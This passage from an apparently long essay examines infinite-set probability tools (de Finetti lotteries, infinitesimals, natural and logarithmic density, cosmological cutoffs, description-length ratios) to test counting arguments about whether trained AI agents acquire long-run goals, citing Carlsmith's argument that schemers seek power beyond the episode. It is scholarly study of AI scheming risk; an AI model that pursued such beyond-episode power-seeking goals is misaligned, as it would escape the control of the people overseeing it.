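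Howson doesn't rely on conglomerability alone, because countably additive probabilities can also violate it when there are uncountably many cases. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Kadane proved in 1984 that, under fairly general conditions, probabilities that are only finitely additive violate it for some division into countably many cases, which countably additive probabilities never do. Howson's own rule also covers only countable collections, since otherwise it would rule out every continuous distribution. De Finetti could answer that if certainty may fail to carry over from uncountably many premises, it may also fail to carry over from countably many.

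Easwaran gives an argument that applies to physical chances as well as to beliefs. It relies on the principle that if two lotteries have the same tickets, the tickets can't all be more likely to win in the second than in the first. If they could, every ticket-holder would prefer the second lottery, although it also has only one winner. De Finetti's fair lottery violates this principle because, as in Hoek's argument about the shaman, every number is more likely to come from the coin than from the lottery. Numbers between 0 and 1 don't cause this problem, because at most countably many of them can have a positive probability, so no other distribution can make every one of them more likely. Anyone who accepts de Finetti's lottery has to reject the principle and say that with infinitely many ticket-holders, an improvement for each of them need not be an improvement overall.

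### Infinitesimal probabilities

Wenmackers and Horsten want to keep more of what we expect from a fair lottery. They start from four intuitions: all tickets have the same probability, every set of tickets has a probability, the probability of a set is the sum of its tickets' probabilities, and the labels on the tickets don't matter. They give up the last one, because relabelling can turn any infinite set of tickets with an infinite complement into any other such set. De Finetti's zero probabilities violate the intuition about sums, which Wenmackers and Horsten satisfy by allowing infinitesimal probabilities.

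Their construction has four steps. For the B goals, in the order W1, B1, W2, B2 and so on, it works like this:

1. Write 1 for each position that has a B goal and 0 for each position that doesn't. This gives the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …
2. Replace each entry with the running total, which is the number of B goals up to that point: 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …
3. Choose a free ultrafilter and treat the whole sequence of totals as a single number. Two sequences stand for the same number if they agree on a large set of positions, and one number is greater than another if its sequence is greater on a large set of positions.
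4. Do the same for the set of all goals and divide. The running totals for all the goals are 1, 2, 3, 4, … Wenmackers and Horsten call the number that this sequence stands for α.

The number α is infinite. For example, it is greater than a million because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … is greater than a million everywhere except in its first million positions. The running totals for any single goal are 1 from some point on, so they represent the number 1. Every goal therefore has the same probability, 1/α, which is infinitesimal because α is infinite. The probability of the whole space is α/α = 1.

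These probabilities have an advantage over de Finetti's zeros when we learn that the goal belongs to a finite set. Five of the first ten goals are B goals, so if we learn that the goal is one of those ten, the probability that it is a B goal is (5/α) / (10/α) = 1/2. With de Finetti's probabilities the same calculation gives 0/0, so we need a separate rule.

Countable additivity is lost, because ordinary infinite sums aren't defined for these numbers. Wenmackers and Horsten replace it with a rule that extends finite addition to α terms, so that α copies of 1/α add up to 1. On their view, de Finetti's probabilities come from rounding each 1/α to 0, and the rounding errors add up to 1. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2018) extends the theory to lotteries over any set and confirms that rounding every probability to the nearest ordinary number gives a finitely additive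 measure that agrees with natural density. De Finetti had considered infinitesimals and called them "a useless complication of language".

### The chance of an even number

The choice of ultrafilter affects the probability of even a simple set like the B goals, which occupy the even positions. The first n positions include n/2 even ones if n is even, and (n − 1)/2 if n is odd. By the third rule for ultrafilters, either the even positions or the odd positions form a large set.

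- If the even positions form a large set, the running totals stand for α/2, and the probability of a B goal is exactly 1/2.
- If the odd positions form a large set, the totals stand for (α − 1)/2, and the probability is 1/2 − 1/(2α). The W goals are then slightly more probable, because the list begins with one.

Both answers are compatible with a fair lottery. Benci and colleagues show that we can choose between them by deciding which finite lotteries the infinite one should resemble. Lotteries with 2, 4, 6 and so on tickets give 1/2, and lotteries with 1, 3, 5 and so on tickets give 1/2 − 1/(2α). If the numbers of tickets are the factorials (1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on), the multiples of any number k have a probability of exactly 1/k. This is tidy, but Wenmackers and Horsten see no convincing reason to insist on it. They conclude that there are as many fair infinite lotteries as free ultrafilters.

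They also write that a different ultrafilter changes the probabilities only by infinitesimal amounts, which is true of the even numbers but not of every set. The striped set has a probability infinitely close to 2/3 with some ultrafilters and to 1/3 with others. If the blocks and gaps grow faster, so that each is many times longer than everything before it, the probability can be infinitely close to 1 or to 0. Kremer (2014) makes this objection in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, arguing that some sets have far less definite probabilities than the odd and even numbers do. So for sets without a natural density, the infinitesimal theory leaves the probabilities as undetermined as de Finetti's theory does.

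### Are infinitesimals too small?

Alexander Pruss argues that infinitesimals are too small to be the probabilities of tickets in a fair infinite lottery. In *Why infinitesimals are too small to help with infinite lotteries* (2012), he compares using them to giving each ticket in a three-ticket lottery a probability of 1/100. This breaks additivity, but 1/100 is also far too small, since each ticket could have a probability of 1/3. Pruss develops the objection further in *Infinitesimals are too small for countably infinite fair lotteries* (2014).

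The comparison with three tickets isn't enough on its own to rule out 1/α, because α copies of 1/α add up to 1 under the new rule, whereas three times 1/100 is less than 1. The coin is a more serious problem because 1/2ⁿ is greater than 1/α for every ordinary number n. Each ticket is therefore more likely to win if we choose the winner by tossing a coin until it lands heads. The principle about ticket-holders, which Easwaran took from an argument Pruss had made against infinitesimals, counts against 1/α as much as against 0.

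No ticket has a better chance of winning in the fair lottery than in the other one, even though the new rule for sums gives both lotteries a total of about 1. The totals can agree because the terms of the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, continued for α terms, eventually become smaller than 1/α. But this happens only at infinite positions, and every ticket has a finite number.

Other problems with de Finetti's lottery also return in a slightly altered form. In Dubins's example, as Howson notes, any number that appears now makes us infinitesimally short of certain that it came from the coin. With two fair lotteries that draw i and j, learning that i is 17 gives a probability of 1 − 17/α that j is greater, and learning that j is 40 gives a probability of 39/α. Before we learn either number, the probability is 1/2 − 1/(2α), which we get by counting all the pairs of numbers up to n and applying the same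 construction. So the probability starts near 1/2 even though we know that learning i will move it near 1 and learning j will move it near 0, whatever the numbers are.

The free bets are less of a problem, because the agent now charges 1/α for each and, by the new rule, takes in $1 altogether. But the agent would also sell the bets for 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, since each price is greater than 1/α, and these prices add up to only 50 cents. To avoid the loss, the agent has to turn down the whole series even though it considers each bet in it good.

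Pruss also objects that nothing determines which infinitesimal is the right one, a complaint similar to one Adam Elga made in 2004. Wenmackers and Horsten answer that α has a clear meaning as the size of the set of whole numbers, though they admit that its exact properties depend on the ultrafilter. *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes*, a 2021 reply to Pruss, argues that the underdetermination affects only what mathematicians call external measures, not internal ones. A lottery with exactly α tickets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on up to α, has an internal measure, which we get by carrying over the formula for finite lotteries. But some of its tickets have infinite numbers. Wenmackers and Horsten had already considered this lottery and concluded that it solves a different problem, since the original question was about a lottery with only the ordinary whole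 numbers.

### The W and B goals under each repair

For the goals about gold coins, the answers depend on how much we ask of a uniform probability.

| What we require | Probability of a B goal, in the order W1, B1, W2, B2, … |
|---|---|
| Every single goal has probability 0 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Any of Schirokauer and Kadane's three requirements | 1/2 |
| Kerkvliet and Meester's conditions | 1/2 |
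| Every single goal has the same infinitesimal probability, with shares taken along the list | 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α) |

Every 1/2 in the table arises because B goals occupy every second place in the list. If we put ten B goals after each W goal, the same methods give 10/11, or a number infinitely close to it, although the goals are the same and still equally probable.

Bartha's approach doesn't avoid this. It lets us say that W1 and B1 are equally probable without giving either a probability. To get a probability for all the B goals together, we have to decide which rearrangements of the goals leave probabilities unchanged. Bartha allows shifts along the list and swaps of finitely many items, and the shifts depend on the list's order. Bartha also requires that we know nothing that could make one item more probable than another. That is plausible for W1 and W2, which differ only in which coin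 counts double. It is less plausible for W1 and B1, since one is about the current episode and the other is about all time, and training might well make one more probable.

Both repairs also imply something odd about the agent's goal. Under de Finetti's probabilities, we should be certain that the serial number of the coin that counts double is greater than a trillion, or than any other number we name. Under infinitesimal probabilities, we should be almost certain. So if someone listed a trillion of these goals, we would have to bet at almost any odds that the agent's actual goal was not on the list.

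## Natural density and its dependence on the order of the list

The natural density of the B goals is 1/2 when the goals are listed in the order W1, B1, W2, B2 and so on. Defining natural density requires no ultrafilters or infinitesimals. Number theorists routinely use it to measure how common a kind of number is, and it is a good candidate for what people mean when they say that most of infinitely many goals have some property.

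### Counting along a list

Suppose A is a set of positions in an infinite list, and A(N) is the number of them among the first N positions. The natural density of A is

d(A) = lim A(N)/N as N → ∞,

if this limit exists. A set of goals has the density of the positions it occupies.

For the multiples of k, A(N) is N/k rounded down. The share A(N)/N therefore differs from 1/k by less than 1/N, so the density is 1/k. For the square numbers, A(N) is √N rounded down, so the share is at most 1/√N. The share is 0.1% for the first million numbers, which include 1,000 squares, and it approaches 0 as N grows. The squares therefore have density 0, although there are infinitely many of them. Every finite set also has density 0, and every set that leaves out only finitely many positions has density 1.

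The numbers that begin with the digit 1 have no density.

| N | Numbers up to N that begin with 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| 99 | 11 | 11.1% |
| 199 | 111 | 55.8% |
| 999 | 111 | 11.1% |
| 1,999 | 1,111 | 55.6% |

The share rises as we pass through the numbers from 1,000 to 1,999, then falls until we reach 10,000, and each rise and fall covers ten times as many numbers as the one before. *Benford's Law, Values of L-functions and the 3x+1 Problem* gives the lower and upper limits of this oscillation as 1/9 and 5/9. These limits are called the lower and upper density of the set. The upper density, lim sup A(N)/N, is the highest value that the share keeps returning to, or coming arbitrarily close to, however far along the list we go. The lower density, lim inf A(N)/N, is the lowest such value. Every set has both, and it has a natural density exactly when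 they are equal.

### Where density falls short of a probability

Natural density isn't countably additive, since each single position has density 0 but the whole list has density 1.

Another shortcoming is that two sets can each have a density while their overlap has none. In the list W1, B1, W2, B2, ..., let S contain Bn if the number n begins with the digit 1, and Wn otherwise. S has density 1/2 because it contains one goal from each pair, and the set of all B goals also has density 1/2. The two sets overlap in the goals Bn for which n begins with 1. Their share of the first 2N goals is half the share of such numbers up to N, so it keeps swinging between about 1/18 and 5/18 as N grows.

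*On Lévy type subgroups of the symmetric group of ω* (Alam and Das, 2026) lists the conditions under which this can't happen. If A and B have densities, then their union has one exactly when their intersection does, and then d(A ∪ B) = d(A) + d(B) − d(A ∩ B). Counting arguments about AI depend on the densities of such intersections. In Carlsmith's argument, for example, a schemer's goal must reach past the episode and also make power worth the effort of getting it. Even if the set of goals meeting each condition has a density in some list, the set meeting both may not.

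### Logarithmic density

Logarithmic density, in which the nth position has a weight of 1/n, settles some of the cases that natural density leaves open. Its formula is

δ(A) = lim (1/ln N) × (the sum of 1/n over all n in A up to N) as N → ∞.

The formula divides by ln N, the natural logarithm of N, because the weights of the first N positions add up to roughly that amount. The numbers from 1,000 to 1,999 have a total weight of about ln 2, or 0.69, while all the numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 have a total weight of about ln 10, or 2.30. These totals are about the same for any other number of digits. The numbers that begin with 1 therefore have a logarithmic density of ln 2/ln 10, or about 0.301.

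This figure is well known from Benford's law, which describes how often each leading digit occurs in many collections of real data. *A Natural Probabilistic Model on the Integers* (2016) calls the leading-digit sets the most prominent examples of sets with a logarithmic density but no natural density. *On Logarithmically Benford Sequences* (2015) notes that if a set has a natural density, its logarithmic density is the same number.

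The remedy is only partial, because some sets have no logarithmic density either. One example is the set of numbers whose number of digits begins with 1. It contains all numbers with one digit, with 10 to 19 digits, with 100 to 199 digits and so on. The numbers of each length have about the same total weight, so the set's share of the weight swings between 1/9 and 5/9, just as the share of numbers beginning with 1 did. Logarithmic density also depends on the order of the list as much as natural density does, because a goal's position determines its weight.

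### The same goals can have any density

Suppose that in a countably infinite set of goals, infinitely many have some property and infinitely many lack it. For any number r from 0 to 1, we can list the goals so that those with the property have density r. We can also list the goals so that those with the property have no density. *Density cardinals* (Brech, Brendle and Telles, 2024) states this theorem for sets of whole numbers.

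For r strictly between 0 and 1, we can build the list greedily. We put the goals that have the property in one queue and the others in another, each in any order, and fill the positions one at a time. Suppose we have filled N positions and k of them hold goals with the property.

1. If k is less than rN, we take the next goal from the queue of goals with the property.
2. Otherwise, we take the next goal from the other queue.

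The difference k − rN starts at 0. When it is negative, we add a goal with the property, which raises it by 1 − r, so it stays below 1 − r. When it is zero or positive, we add a goal without the property, which lowers it by r, so it never falls below −r. The difference therefore stays between −1 and 1. Dividing by N shows that the share k/N is within 1/N of r, so it approaches r as N grows.

If we stopped taking goals with the property, k would stay fixed while rN grew without limit. If we stopped taking the others, k would grow by 1 at each step and rN only by r. In both cases the difference between k and rN would leave its range, which we have just shown to be impossible. So we take goals from each queue infinitely often, and every goal eventually gets a place in the list.

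To get density 0, we put the goals with the property in the square positions and the other goals everywhere else. To get density 1, we do the reverse. To get no density at all, we put the goals with the property in the positions whose number begins with the digit 1.

For the goals about gold coins, let the property be "is a B goal". With r = 1/2, the procedure gives W1, B1, W2, B2 and so on. With r = 2/3, it gives W1, B1, B2, W2, B3, B4 and so on, with two B goals after each W goal. If we put the B goals at the square positions instead, the list begins B1, W1, W2, B2, W3, W4, W5, W6, B3, and the B goals have density 0. All three lists contain every W goal and every B goal exactly once.

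Brech and colleagues compare the theorem with a result that Bernhard Riemann proved about infinite sums. The sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … approaches about 0.693. If we reorder the terms so that two negative terms follow each positive one, we get 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which approaches half that value. Other orders can give any total we like.

Brech and colleagues prove that, for any such set, a typical order (in a topological sense of "typical") gives a lower density of 0 and an upper density of 1, so strange results don't require a contrived order. However the first million goals are arranged, we can continue with W goals until the B goals' share falls below 1%, then with B goals until it passes 99%, and so on. (This isn't a claim about randomly chosen orders, which would require a probability distribution over orders.) They also show that for any countable collection of orders,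 there is an infinite set with density 0 in all of them. By the theorem, the same set has density 1 in some other order. So even if a property has the same density in every order we try, it may have a different density in the next one.

### Which changes of order matter

Many reorderings change no densities. If we swap the two goals in each pair, so that the list begins B1, W1, B2, W2, we replace at most one of the first n goals, for any n, and the B goals therefore still have density 1/2.

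Alam and Das give a general bound. Let κ(N) be the number of goals among the first N that a reordering moves beyond position N. The same number of goals must move in to replace them, so the count A(N) can change by at most κ(N). If κ(N)/N approaches zero, no density changes. The reorderings that meet this condition form the Lévy group.

A rearrangement that lists two B goals per W goal instead of one fails the condition. The first 600 goals of the original list include W1 to W300. In the new list W201 is at position 601, so the 100 goals from W201 to W300 move past position 600. They make up 1/6 of those 600 goals, and the density of the B goals rises by the same amount, from 1/2 to 2/3.

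Nathanson and Parikh prove in *Density of sets of natural numbers and the Lévy group* that if every set with a density still has one after a reordering, then the reordering changes none of the densities. So a reordering that changes the density of one set must leave some other set without a density. Here, one such set is S, which contains one goal from each pair. It has density 1/2 in the original list, but in the new list its share keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

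A person who wants to use density therefore has to justify the rate at which goals of each kind appear in the list, though not the exact position of every goal. This rate is the density they wanted to find.

### No probability survives every relabelling

One response is to look for a probability that doesn't depend on a list. Norton argues that a lottery is fair only if it has this property, which he calls label independence. If we rearrange the numbers on the faces of a fair die, every true statement about the chances of the numbers remains true. Norton thinks the same should hold for a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets.

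No finitely additive probability defined on all sets of tickets can satisfy this. Pruss's short proof, applied to our goals, runs as follows.

1. Take any two sets of goals that are infinite and have infinite complements. We can pair off the members of one set with the members of the other, and the goals outside one with the goals outside the other. This gives a relabelling that turns one set into the other.
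2. By label independence, all such sets have the same probability, p.
3. The B goals have probability p, and so do the B goals with even numbers and the B goals with odd numbers.
4. By finite additivity, p = p + p, so p = 0.
5. The W goals also have probability p, so the W and B goals together have probability 0. But they include all the goals, so this probability should be 1.

The proof doesn't use countable additivity, so giving up that axiom, as de Finetti did, doesn't help here. Infinitesimal probabilities don't help either, because p = 2p implies p = 0 for them too.

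Leaving some sets without a probability avoids the contradiction only if we leave out every infinite set with an infinite complement. Pruss (2020) observes in *Label independence and lotteries* that one such set is enough to cause the contradiction. If it has a probability, label independence gives the same probability to all the others. Pruss credits the remaining option to the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. It gives every finite set of tickets probability 0, every set that omits only finitely many tickets probability 1, and no other set a probability. Pruss proves that this is the only finitely additive, real-valued probability that stays the same under every relabelling, apart from a trivial one that assigns probabilities only to the empty set and the whole space. On van Inwagen's proposal, we can be certain that an agent's goal isn't W1, but the claim that it is a B goal has no probability.

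Label independence may be too strong a requirement. Some relabellings of the numbers between 0 and 1 turn a set of measure 1 into a set of measure 0, so it would also rule out the ordinary uniform distribution on that interval. One reply in the discussion below Pruss's post is that a uniform choice of such a number isn't really a fair lottery, because it depends on the structure of the number line, where some numbers are closer together than others. On this view, a distribution can be uniform only relative to some structure on the possibilities, such as length. An infinite set of goals has no such structure until we supply it.

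### Chances without numbers

Norton accepts label independence and gives up probability. Norton (2018), in *Eternal inflation*, proposes a weaker logic in which each set of outcomes has one of these chances:

- A set with n members has chance Vn, which Norton reads as "unlikely".
- An infinite set with an infinite complement has chance V∞, "as likely as not".
- A set that leaves out exactly n outcomes has chance V−n, "likely".

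The empty set has chance V0 and is certain not to happen, while the set of all outcomes has chance V−0 and is certain to happen. The chances are ordered, with V0 < V1 < V2 < … < V∞ < … < V−2 < V−1 < V−0, but we can't add them. The B goals with even numbers and the B goals with odd numbers each have chance V∞, and so do all the B goals together. The W goals also have chance V∞, but the W and B goals together have chance V−0. So the chances of two separate sets don't determine the chance of their union.

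This logic still allows some comparisons. Suppose we draw 1,000 numbers from a fair infinite lottery. Norton points out that the numbers are less likely to all be below a trillion than to all be the same, because only finitely many results meet the first description and infinitely many meet the second. But we can't use this logic to learn from frequencies. For every n from 0 to 1,000, the chance that exactly n of the draws are even is V∞. If training worked like such a lottery and we trained 1,000 systems, we would have no more reason to expect about half of them to have long-run goals than to expect none or all of them to.

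The main objection is that a set can be as likely as a small part of itself. The B goals have chance V∞, and so do the B goals whose number is divisible by a trillion. Norton and Parker (2022), in *Infinite lottery paradox*, present this as a conflict between two plausible principles, label independence and containment. Under containment, a multiple of four is strictly less likely than an even number, because every multiple of four is even but some even numbers aren't multiples of four. Norton gives up containment. Parker (2020), in *Comparative infinite lottery logic*, replies that Norton's negative results depend on treating a set's chance as a value it has on its own. Parker prefers to compare sets directly, counting a set as less likely than another that contains it. This restores containment, but it doesn't help us compare the W goals with the B goals, because the two sets don't overlap.

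Wenmackers thinks Norton gives up too early. If we know only that a finite lottery is fair, we can't work out the probability that ticket 7 wins, because we don't know how many tickets there are. We then try to find out or estimate the number of tickets, rather than conclude that probability doesn't apply to finite lotteries. Wenmackers argues that, in the same way, a description of an infinite lottery that gives no information about its tickets is incomplete, and more information might supply an order.

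### Are some orders natural?

For whole numbers, their usual order can supply the extra information. Wenmackers considers natural density well motivated because it follows that order in the simplest possible way, but it is still a choice. The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that an infinite set should enter probability theory only as the limit of a specified sequence of finite sets. In a passage that Wenmackers quotes, he says that the probability of an even number can have "any answer we please", depending on the limiting process. On this view, the question is incomplete until we state the process, which then determines the answer.

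Wenmackers also notes that this defence fails if we numbered the items arbitrarily, because the order of the numbers then has nothing to do with the items. The gold coins have serial numbers, which give us one order for the W goals and another for the B goals, but they don't determine how to merge the two. Alternating between W and B goals builds in the answer of 1/2.

Another simple rule for ordering the list favours long-run goals. Suppose we replace the B goals with a larger family of long-run goals, each with one number for the coin that counts double and another for the year in which the agent stops caring about coins. We list the goals in stages, so that by the end of stage N we have listed every goal whose numbers are at most N. These are N of the W goals and N² of the long-run goals. The W goals' share is therefore 1/(N + 1), which is 1% at stage 99 and approaches 0 as N grows, so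 the long-run goals have density 1. People may have something like this in mind when they say that long-run goals far outnumber the others, since a goal that extends past the episode has one more detail to vary.

But we could also take one goal of each kind in turn from this larger family, and the density of the long-run goals would again be 1/2. Or we could give the short-run goals a second number, such as the fraction of the episode during which the special coin counts double. Each stage would then complete N² goals of each kind, so listing the goals by stage would also give 1/2. Anyone who argues for density 1 therefore has to explain why the list should proceed by the size of the numbers and why the long-run goals should have more details to vary than the short-run ones. Listing goals by the length of their descriptions is an attempt to settle both questions with one rule.

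### The measure problem in cosmology

Cosmologists face the same difficulty with universes instead of goals. According to the theory of inflation, the early universe expanded extremely fast for a period. In many versions of the theory, this expansion stops in some regions, which become pocket universes like ours, while the space between them keeps expanding forever and produces more. The result is infinitely many pocket universes, which may differ in their physical constants.

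We would like to predict what we should observe by counting how often each possible observation occurs. In *Making predictions in the multiverse*, Freivogel (2011) writes the ratio of the probabilities of two observations, A and B, as N_A/N_B, where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times A and B occur in the multiverse. Both numbers are infinite, so the ratio has no definite value. The search for a rule that gives the ratio a definite value is called the measure problem in cosmology.

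Norton traces the standard illustration to the physicist Alan Guth. If we list the whole numbers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, then 2/3 of them seem to be odd. Paul Steinhardt, another physicist, uses a sack of infinitely many quarters and pennies. If we take out one of each at a time, the two seem equally common, but if we take out ten quarters for each penny, quarters seem ten times as common.

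Most proposals for solving the problem use a cutoff. We choose a way of measuring time throughout the multiverse, count only the observations made before some time t, and let t increase without limit. Pruss writes the result as

μ(A) = lim |A ∩ Un| / |Un| as n → ∞,

where U1, U2, U3 and so on are growing finite sets that eventually take in every observer, and the bars stand for the number of members. Natural density is the special case in which Un consists of the first n items in a list. Like natural density, μ isn't countably additive, and two sets can have a value while their intersection has none.

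The simplest cutoff uses proper time, the time shown by a clock drifting with the expanding space. The number of pocket universes grows exponentially, roughly as e^(3Ht), where H is the expansion rate of the fastest-growing kind of space. An observer who lives T years after the start of a pocket universe is counted only if that pocket formed at least T years before the cutoff. Raising T by ΔT therefore divides the number of eligible pockets by e^(3HΔT). Since H is enormous, young universes dominate the count. Freivogel reports that living 13 billion years after the local big bang is exp(10⁶⁰) times as probable as living 13.7 billion years after it, as we do. According to *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007), even observers in a universe one minute younger than ours are overwhelmingly more probable than we are. Physicists call this the youngness problem, and *Inflationary paradigm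 after Planck 2013* (2013) concludes that observation emphatically rules out the proper-time cutoff.

The scale-factor cutoff measures time by how much space has expanded. Every region then grows by the same factor in each unit of time, so fast-growing regions gain no advantage and the youngness problem disappears. Changing the clock in this way changes only the order in which we count the multiverse's observers. Linde and Noorbala (2010), in *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation*, treat the scale-factor cutoff as one of a family of cutoffs with different clocks. They acknowledge that a pessimist could see it as the ultimate example of predictions that are exponentially unstable under a change of clock.

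Exponential growth explains why the choice of clock matters so much. In an ordinary list, moving the cut from position N to position N + 1 changes a share by at most about 1/N. But if a population doubles every hour, half of everyone who has ever lived arrived within the last hour, however long we wait. Two clocks that differ by an hour on some of the arrivals can therefore differ on a large part of the total. In terms of the bound from Alam and Das, κ(N)/N doesn't approach zero. Freivogel also notes that a fixed fraction of the observers born before the cutoff reach it before they die. If we take the cutoff literally, we should assign some probability to time ending in our lifetime.

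Wenmackers describes a similar disagreement about the probability that a universe goes through inflation at all. Gary Gibbons and Neil Turok (2008) and Sean Carroll and Heywood Tam (2010) started from the same measure over a simple family of universes. The measure's total is infinite because of the universes that are almost perfectly flat. Gibbons and Turok treated all universes indistinguishable from a perfectly flat one as the same universe, and found that inflation was exponentially improbable. Carroll and Tam kept them as separate possibilities, and concluded that almost every universe is nearly flat.

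A cosmologist can test a cutoff against what we see, unlike someone who lists goals. The youngness problem is one such test. Another involves Boltzmann brains, observers that form by chance fluctuations in nearly empty space and have false memories of an ordinary life. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) proposes to reject any measure on which these brains greatly outnumber normal observers. By 2011, Freivogel thought only two or three proposals were left, partly because several that sounded different had turned out to be equivalent.

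These tests haven't settled the matter. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) says that the problem is not fully solved but that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) says instead that the choice of cutoff is arbitrary and the predictions vary widely. Janssen's *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) still lists the problem as unsolved.

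Some philosophers think that cosmologists don't need to find the one correct cutoff. In *Self-Locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, Arntzenius and Dorr (2016) interpret a cosmologist's measure as a Bayesian prior, which is how probable we think it is, before looking at the evidence, that we are in one place rather than another. A person could likewise treat an order of goals as a prior opinion about which goals are likely. This is consistent, but it gives someone with a different prior no reason to change their mind.

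Norton describes a case in which the order makes no difference. Suppose infinitely many fair coins have been tossed, and one of them is ours. The probability that ours landed heads is 1/2, however many others there are, because we know how coin tosses work. We don't need to count heads and tails across the whole collection, which would give an answer that depends on the order in which we counted. In the same way, if we knew how often a training process produces long-run goals, we could apply that figure to a particular system without listing the goals it might have had.

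## Ratios over ever longer goal descriptions

If we order goals by the length of their descriptions, one rule covers every kind of goal, and we don't have to decide how to merge the W goals with the B goals. Suppose we choose a language with finitely many symbols, and let Dn be the set of goals it can describe in at most n symbols. Each Dn is finite, and every goal that has a description belongs to Dn once n is large enough. The limiting ratio of a set of goals is the limit of its share of Dn as n grows, if this limit exists. This is the cosmologists' cutoff formula with description length in place of time.

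The limiting ratio needs fewer choices than natural density, because the order of descriptions of the same length doesn't matter. For example, half of the bit strings of every length begin with 0, so these strings have a limiting ratio of 1/2. But they have no natural density if bit strings are listed by length and then alphabetically. They come first within each length, so their share of the list so far rises to about 2/3 halfway through the length and then falls back to 1/2. Like natural density, though, the limiting ratio isn't countably additive.

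### The longest descriptions dominate

There are two strings of one bit, four of two bits and 2ⁿ of n bits, so each length has more strings than all the shorter lengths combined. Of the strings with at most n bits, just over half have exactly n, and about 99.9% have one of the ten longest lengths. For an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, 96% of the texts up to a given length have exactly that length.

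The limiting ratio therefore depends only on goals with enormously long descriptions. Even if every goal anyone has ever written down were a W goal, the B goals could still have a limiting ratio of 1.

Some sets have no limiting ratio. If A contains the goals whose descriptions have an even number of bits, its share of the goals with descriptions of at most n bits is about 2/3 when n is even and about 1/3 when n is odd.

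### A few extra bits

Suppose we write the coins' serial numbers in binary. The description of W*k* is an opening of *a* bits, which means "gather gold coins within the episode, counting double the coin numbered", followed by the numeral for *k*. The description of B*k* has the same form, but its opening is *m* bits longer.

There are 2ᴸ − 1 numerals with at most L digits. Descriptions of at most n bits therefore cover 2ⁿ⁻ᵃ − 1 of the W goals and 2ⁿ⁻ᵃ⁻ᵐ − 1 of the B goals. As n grows, the ratio of W goals to B goals approaches 2ᵐ to 1, and the W goals' share of the total approaches 2ᵐ/(2ᵐ + 1).

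| Extra bits in each B description (m) | Limiting share of W goals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 4/5 |
| 10 | 1,024/1,025, or more than 0.999 |

The goals are the same in every row, and each W goal still has exactly one B partner. If the W descriptions are longer, the shares are reversed.

Ordinary wording has the same effect. With decimal serial numbers, each extra character in a phrase divides the count by ten. "Within this episode" has 19 characters and "over all time" has 13, so in a language with these phrases the B goals outnumber the W goals by a million to one. If the language uses "now" and "for ever" instead, the W goals outnumber the B goals by 100,000 to one. Someone who thinks goals have no time limits by default might prefer a language in which a B goal needs no phrase about time. The B goals would then outnumber the W goals by an even larger factor, but only because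 the language treats long-run goals as the default.

The last section left open whether long-run goals are more numerous because they have an extra detail to vary, such as the year in which the agent stops caring about coins. When goals are ordered by length, the answer depends on the punctuation used to write them. Suppose each long-run goal now has two binary numbers separated by a special symbol. If the numbers and the separator take up L symbols, there are (L − 2) × 2ᴸ⁻³ ways to fill them, compared with 2ᴸ⁻¹ ways to write a single number of L digits. The first count is (L − 2)/4 times the second, and this factor grows without limit as L increases. The long-run goals therefore have a limiting ratio of 1, however many extra symbols their opening needs.

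Now suppose the language has only the symbols 0 and 1, so it must mark the end of the first number in some other way. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) mention a simple method in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, which is to write every bit twice and then add 01. A first number of d digits then takes 2d + 2 bits. For each d, there are 2ᵈ⁻¹ first numbers and 2ᴸ⁻²ᵈ⁻³ second numbers that bring the total to L bits. Summing the products over d gives about 2ᴸ⁻⁴ pairs, one eighth of the count for single numbers. If the openings are equally long, the limiting ratio for the W goals is now 8/9, whereas it was 0 when a special symbol separated the numbers.

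### The invariance theorem

A well-known theorem seems to make description length nearly independent of the language. Let C_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x in the programming language U. U is optimal if, for every other language V, there is a constant c such that

C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + c for every x.

Optimal languages exist because a program in U can begin with a fixed-length interpreter for V and continue with a program written in V. The lengths of a goal's shortest programs in any two optimal languages therefore differ by at most some constant, which is the same for every goal. If the shortest program for a goal has a million bits, a difference of 1,000 bits hardly matters.

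A constant difference in description length matters a great deal when we count goals, because it multiplies the count by a constant factor. Suppose that the B descriptions are ten bits longer than the W descriptions in one language and ten bits shorter in another. No goal's description length differs by more than ten bits between the two languages, yet the W goals have a share above 0.999 in the first and below 0.001 in the second. If translating between the languages took an interpreter of 1,000 bits, the factor could be as large as 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Exponential growth makes the choice of language matter here, just as it makes the choice of clock matter in cosmology.

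The theorem does let us set aside some strange languages. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, describes one called SpaciousC++. If the first half of a program is all spaces, it runs like a program in C++, a common programming language. Otherwise it stops immediately. We can translate any C++ program into SpaciousC++ by putting enough spaces in front of it, but almost every SpaciousC++ program stops immediately. Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result", because we learn nothing from it about the programs we care about. SpaciousC++ is not optimal, since the translation doubles a program's length instead of adding a constant.

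But optimal languages can also differ as much as we like in the share of their programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Bienvenu and colleagues consider the upper density x of these programs as the length grows. We can make a new language by putting a 0 in front of every old program and letting every program that begins with 1 halt at once. Each old program is only one bit longer, so the new language is still optimal, but its upper density is (1 + x)/2. If the programs that begin with 1 run forever instead, the upper density is x/2. Making the first change ten times raises the upper density above 0.999, and making the second ten times lowers it below 0.001, whatever it was at the start.

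### Counting descriptions or counting goals

The programs that begin with 1 in these new languages all do the same thing, so one might object that they should count only once. So far each goal has had a single description, but in a realistic language most goals have many, so we must decide whether to count descriptions or the distinct goals they express.

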